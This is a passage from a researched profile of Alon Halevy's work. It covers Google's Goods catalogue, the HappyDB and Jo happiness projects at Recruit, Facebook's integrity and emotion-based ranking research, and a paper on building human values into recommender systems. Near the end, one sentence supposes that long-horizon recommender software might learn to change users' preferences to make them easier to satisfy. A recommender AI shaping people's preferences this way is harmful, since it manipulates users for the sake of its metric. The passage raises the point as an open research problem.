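Google had a similar problem with its own data. Its engineers produced billions of data sets in many formats and storage systems, with no central place to look for them. Google built Goods to address this, and Halevy and six colleagues described it in two papers in 2016, after he had left the company. The papers list their authors alphabetically, so Halevy's name coming first does not show how much of the work he did.

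Goods crawled Google's internal systems and built a catalogue of the files, databases and spreadsheets it found. The catalogue recorded each data set's owner, timestamps and schema, and its relationships to other data sets, such as similarity or origin (Halevy, Korn and colleagues, *Goods*, 2016). Engineers could use it to find data sets, monitor them and add notes for colleagues.

Companies often try to solve this problem by requiring every team to register its data or move it into one system. Goods worked "post-hoc", collecting its information after teams had created their data however they liked. The second paper, *Managing Google's data lake* (Halevy, Korn and colleagues, 2016), presents this as the system's main attraction because it did not disrupt anyone's work. It also made the task harder, because the software had to infer what no one had written down. The design closely resembles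 the catalogue Halevy had proposed for dataspaces in 2005.

Google launched Dataset Search, a public search engine for data sets, in September 2018. There is no evidence that Halevy helped to create it. Natasha Noy leads the team, according to UCSB's *Convergence Accelerator*. *Building Google Dataset Search and Fostering an Open Data Ecosystem* (Burgess and Noy, 2018), an account of the launch, thanks 13 people by name, and Halevy is not one of them. He also did not co-write the 2019 paper on the system.

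Goods is indirectly connected to Dataset Search through Noy, who co-authored both Goods papers. *Google Dataset Search* (Noy, Burgess and Brickley, 2019) also mentions earlier "post-hoc" work on data inside companies. But Goods required nothing from the engineers who produced the data, while Dataset Search finds a data set only if its publisher has added a description in a standard format to the web page.

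### Privacy and wrong conclusions

Halevy spoke about the risks of this work in the Stanford interview, part of a series that began in 2014, while he was still at Google. "Data integration and privacy don't go well together," he said. He gave the example of his car's manufacturer, which knew how he drove and could share that with insurance companies.

He also described a case involving data that was already public. Journalists in New York State requested the records of gun permits in one county and put them on an online map, where anyone could check whether a neighbour had a permit. Within two days people were harassing the journalists, as Halevy put it, "for making public information more public". He did not say whether the journalists had been right to publish, but said the case raised "questions we don't know how to answer".

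This was an awkward example for him. The records had been hard to use while they sat in a drawer, which gave the permit holders some protection. Fusion Tables was meant to remove that difficulty by letting people without training put a table on a map and combine it with other tables.

Halevy also worried that people would draw wrong conclusions from data. He thought universities could never train enough specialists, so everyone else needed tools for analysis, but he called it "dangerous" when they got the analysis wrong. Fusion Tables offered limited protection, since a map can reveal a city placed in the wrong country but not a difference in how two countries count malaria cases. Halevy had told RVZ in 2011 that users were responsible for keeping their data current and free of duplicates, and that he hoped the visualisations would help them spot inconsistencies.

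## From happiness research at Recruit to the effects of social media at Meta

At Google, Halevy had worried about privacy and misread data, but his aim was still to make data easier to use. After he left in 2015, he began to study well-being itself, first at the Japanese company Recruit and then at Facebook. He explained his interest in happiness in interviews in 2016 and 2018, before he moved to Facebook, so the link between his research at the two companies is an inference from the work itself.

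### Recruit and the question of happier decisions

Recruit helps people find jobs, homes, schools, wedding venues and restaurants. On 4 November 2015 it announced that Halevy would head its AI laboratory, the Recruit Institute of Technology, from a new main site in Silicon Valley. Recruit Holdings' *Alon Halevy, a world-renowned authority on data management and AI* (2015) gives commercial reasons for the appointment and does not mention happiness. Recruit wanted new technology for its recruitment and marketing businesses, and Halevy had managed research at Google and founded two start-ups that larger companies bought.

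Five months later, Halevy told Zicari (2016), in *Recruit Institute of Technology. Interview with Alon Halevy*, that the lab would improve Recruit's products, publish research and use technology for social good. Much of his planned research was familiar, such as helping people in a company find, understand and combine its data sets. But because Recruit was a "lifestyle company", he also wanted to know whether technology could "steer you towards decisions that will make you happier over time". He added that computer scientists alone could not even ask the right questions.

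Zicari also asked who would be responsible if people delegated decisions to machines, and what ethical duties the designers had. Halevy referred him to an earlier answer by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, and said he could not put it better. He offered no view of his own. Yet a lab that hoped to steer people's decisions would have to face these questions, especially when its parent company made money from some of those decisions.

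The lab pursued both lines of research. In 2017 it released BigGorilla, an open-source system for preparing data. That October, Recruit Holdings' *Technology Creates New Possibilities for the Future in Recruit Group's Business* (2017) described the other, an AI agent that would anticipate people's wishes and help them make better decisions.

### HappyDB and Jo

The agent, Jo, was a journaling assistant. Users would describe their day, and Jo would identify which activities made them happy and help them plan more of these. Halevy explained the idea to Zicari (2018), in *On happiness and AI-powered journaling. Interview with Alon Halevy*. Psychologists had found that well-being depends partly on what people choose to do each day, he said, but people often choose badly because they expect more happiness from money or, in his example, from writing another paper.

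*HappyDB* (Asai, Evensen and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that genes determine 50% of happiness, life circumstances 10% and behaviour 40%. These percentages describe differences between people in a population, so they don't show that any one person can change 40% of their own happiness. The case for Jo required only the weaker claim that habits affect happiness.

It also had to understand ordinary sentences. If a user writes "I had dinner with my husband", the cause of happiness could be the meal, the company, or an evening without the children, which the sentence doesn't mention. For research on this problem, the lab paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe what had made them happy. Between March and June 2017, 10,843 workers supplied 100,922 moments, half from the past 24 hours and half from the past three months.

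The team found that its instructions could influence the answers. In a trial batch of 300 moments, workers who had seen five examples used words from those examples 213 times. The same words occurred 126 times in a batch without the examples, so the team dropped the examples.

The researchers then trained a classifier to sort the moments into seven categories:

| Category | Past 24 hours | Past three months |
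|---|---|---|
| Affection (family, loved ones, pets) | 32.7% | 35.1% |
| Achievement | 30.9% | 36.5% |
| Enjoying the moment | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| Bonding (friends, colleagues) | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Leisure | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Nature | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Exercise | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The data don't quite show what Asai and colleagues concluded, that everyday activities bring short-term happiness while longer-term happiness is more likely to come from loved ones and achievements. People may forget a pleasant meal after two months, so the table may reflect memory rather than how long happiness lasts. The classifier also found only half of the moments that belonged under "enjoying the moment", a category in which the two periods differ markedly. Halevy made a more modest claim in the interview, calling the moments "not surprising in nature" and saying the challenge was that people described them in so many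 different ways.

HappyDB can't show how anyone's happiness changes over time. The workers gave 9.3 moments each on average, but nobody followed them over a set period or measured how happy they were. Halevy told Zicari that each worker had given only two or three replies, which roughly matches that average if he was counting sets, because the instructions asked for three moments at a time. Neither the paper nor the interview reports any test of whether Jo made its users happier.

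Halevy also saw well-being as a data integration problem. He said an assistant could give better advice if it combined a user's social media posts, photos and data from wearable devices. He called the privacy issues "obvious but surmountable", though he had earlier remarked that data integration and privacy don't go well together. Asai and colleagues suggested that advertisers could also use the technology, to analyse which products and services make people happy.

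### Finding and limiting harmful content

Halevy ran the lab, by then called Megagon Labs, until December 2018, according to Underline, and joined Facebook AI the following August. A year later, he and seven colleagues there published *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of integrity, the industry's word for finding and limiting harmful content and behaviour. They drew on their experience at Facebook but noted that the paper did not set out the company's position.

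Social media companies had typically discovered one kind of violation at a time and given each its own team. Halevy and his colleagues proposed organising the work around three things all violations have in common, namely the origin of a post, its contents and people's reactions to it. A better technique for analysing any of these could then help against hate speech, drug sales and misinformation.

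The content of a post is difficult to analyse because its meaning depends on context. A network may ban pictures of bloody bodies but allow a birth scene. A caption such as "love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a picture of a rose and an insult over a picture of a skunk. Separate programs for checking the text and the image would both miss the insult. The paper therefore favoured "early fusion", in which a single classifier receives the text and image together before making any prediction.

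In the process they describe, classifiers inspect each new post, and users can report posts too. The system deletes a post immediately only if the classifier is very confident. It sends doubtful posts to paid reviewers and may demote those posts in the meantime, placing them lower in people's feeds so that fewer people see them. If several reviewers agree that a post breaks the rules, the network removes it, and the author can appeal. Outside fact-checkers judge factual claims, and the system applies their verdict to identical copies. Networks also demote some material without removing it, such as clickbait.

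Missing a violation can cause serious harm, so the authors wanted classifiers to flag too many posts rather than too few and leave most final decisions to people. Other users' reactions can settle some doubtful cases. If 15 of the first 1,000 views of a news story lead to comments expressing disbelief, the story is more likely to be a hoax. When a post only hints at a suicide attempt, comments from friends who ask where the person is or talk of calling the police may be a clearer signal than the post itself.

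It is harder to tell whether the whole process works. One measure is prevalence, the amount of violating content that the system missed, preferably counted by how often people saw it. But prevalence can rise after successful enforcement because determined offenders change their methods, and it is of little use for rare, severe violations such as child abuse. Halevy and colleagues explain these problems clearly but give no overall results for Facebook. Their measures are also based on each company's rules, so they don't count posts that leave readers worse off without breaking a rule.

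### Predicting how readers will feel

Halevy's work with Jane Dwivedi-Yu, also at Facebook, dealt with posts that a social network allows. This work is the most clearly linked to HappyDB because it also used software to infer people's feelings from what they write.

They began with a single response, inspiration. In *Detecting Inspiring Content on Social Media*, Ignat, Boureau and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier that correctly classified about 87% of posts from Reddit, a discussion site. When the same kind of model was trained on Facebook posts instead, its accuracy on Reddit was 68%. The 87% figure probably overstates the classifier's accuracy, because an earlier version had helped to select and label the posts. The human annotators agreed only modestly.

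Labelling posts by hand is expensive, so in *That's so cute!* Dwivedi-Yu and Halevy derived labels from readers' comments. If several people reply "This is so cute", the post is probably adorable. They called the method CARE and released 230,000 annotations.

In *Affective Signals in a Social Media Recommender System*, Dwivedi-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) brought these ideas into Facebook's ranking. They defined 15 responses to posts, including entertained, informed, connected and scared. They separated anger about something worth knowing from anger at spam and abuse, because a network might want to show only the first kind of post. They predicted the reader's response rather than the mood of the post's author, partly because they considered it "ethically questionable" to detect an author's emotional state.

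The system took four steps to build:

1. **Collect labels.** Annotators labelled nearly 820,000 posts, with five people judging how "someone" might feel about each. CARE added 4 million labels from comments.
2. **Make them personal.** If annotators had called a post inspiring and a user had liked it, the researchers assumed that it had inspired that user. This doesn't work for anger, sadness or fear, since liking a sad post doesn't mean that it made the user sad. They left those responses out of the training.
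3. **Train the model.** One part of the model processed the post and another the user. A third combined the two to predict 23 outcomes: 11 emotional responses and 12 actions, such as sharing, hiding or reporting a post.
4. **Add it to the ranking.** The researchers took the model's summary of each post, a list of 32 numbers, and fed it into an existing program that predicted how a user would answer a survey question about the post.

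They first tested the new program on about 1.5 million survey responses. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and calculated how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score it closed:

```
improvement = (new AUC - old AUC) / (1 - old AUC)
```

The result was more than 8%. If the old score had been 0.75, for example, an 8% improvement would have raised it to 0.77.

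In a 14-day experiment with more than 20 million users, the new program reduced the visibility of content such as misinformation and engagement bait by more than 0.6%. Likes rose by about 0.4%. Facebook then extended the program to more users, and the trends generally held.

These effects are small, though on a network of Facebook's size even a small percentage means many views. The drop in harmful content is the stronger result. More likes do not show that people felt better, and Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied responses to single posts rather than whole sessions. The system also learned about anger only indirectly, from signals such as angry reactions and reports.

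### Why engagement is a poor measure of value

Halevy was the second of 21 authors on *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a July 2022 paper on what recommender systems should aim for. His co-authors came from companies such as Google and Spotify, the BBC, universities and non-profit organisations, so the paper's positions are joint ones. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) define values as what people consider important in life.

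Most recommender systems try to maximise engagement instead. As Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* explains, they predict actions such as clicks and comments, give each a weight and add them up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like is worth one point and a comment five:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's good news | 20% | 1% | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
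| A political insult | 5% | 6% | 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35 |

The insult ranks higher, even if every comment on it is a complaint.

Companies rely on such data because users produce so much of it. But people may click out of habit, because they lack information or because nothing better is available. Time spent on a page can also mislead. If older users read more slowly, the system will overestimate how much they enjoy what they read. Stray and colleagues also point to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or systems optimise for it.

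Research on Twitter supports their concern. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content but risked reinforcing echo chambers.

### Choosing, measuring and building in values

To choose values, the 21 authors combined four existing lists, added ideas from other ethical traditions and consulted about 40 members of Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. They didn't rank the results or present them as universal. For each value they suggested ways to measure and promote it, as in these examples:

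| Value | Possible measure | Possible design |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Whether users stay over the long term | Show more of what users rate highly |
| Control | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed" | Settings for what the system recommends |
| Well-being | Questionnaires on satisfaction with life | Limits on screen time |
| Inspiration | A psychological scale of how inspired people feel | Rank posts higher if a classifier finds them inspiring |

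The classifier in the last row is the one that Halevy had helped to develop.

Surveys measure values more directly than clicks do, but companies can survey only a small fraction of their users. The authors prefer to solve this by training a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and by continually checking its predictions against real answers. Facebook's experiment with emotional responses had improved a model of this kind.

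They illustrate the rest of the process with a news service that wants its readers to understand opposing political views. Its designers first investigate whether showing people such views could backfire. They then ask human raters whether sets of articles contain constructive contributions from several sides, train a model on the ratings and use it to rank articles. If tests show that engagement falls, the company has to decide how much loss it will accept. It also sets limits so that later changes don't undo the gain. Finally, it uses surveys and interviews to find out whether readers have become more tolerant, since people could see more varied articles without changing their attitudes.

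Some people had asked the authors why they wrote about values rather than harms, since preventing depression, for instance, seems more urgent than keeping users happy. They replied that a system has to optimise for something. A news service that bans false news still has to choose which of the many true stories to show. This argument is more convincing for engineering than as a guide for regulators, because people may agree on which harms to prevent and still disagree about what a good news feed looks like. The authors list the lack of an agreed process for choosing values and settling conflicts between them as an open problem.

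Other problems are more technical. Most systems optimise for a user's immediate response, while effects on well-being may take months to appear. Software that plans further ahead might learn to make users easier to satisfy by changing their preferences. Researchers struggle to tell whether social media makes people depressed or depressed people use it more, and the experiments that could answer this often need a company's cooperation. Giving users more control has had limited success, because most settings are used by only a few percent of people.

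Researchers have since tried out some of these ideas. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a library of values for re-ranking social media feeds in real time. It draws partly on a 2022 set of 30 values for recommender systems, almost certainly the list by Stray and colleagues. In a user study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants adjusted sliders for different values. They found it useful that values applied across many topics, and one hoped to see opposing political views without the "rage-bait". But several could not predict how a slider would change their feed, a problem Stray and colleagues had already identified in existing controls.

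### Language models and Google Cloud

Halevy also continued to work on databases and language at Meta, according to the ACL Anthology's list of his papers (*Alon Halevy*). In 2023 he and four co-authors published NormBank, a collection of 155,000 social norms that depend on details of the situation, such as whether someone in a restaurant is a customer or a waiter. The integrity survey had called for this kind of background knowledge to help software judge posts. Another paper from that year proposed improving language models that look up outside information by adding three ideas familiar from his work on data integration: views, a query planner and a record of where each answer came from.

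Halevy has been a Distinguished Engineer at Google Cloud since 2024. The journal version of the paper on human values appeared that year in *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*.
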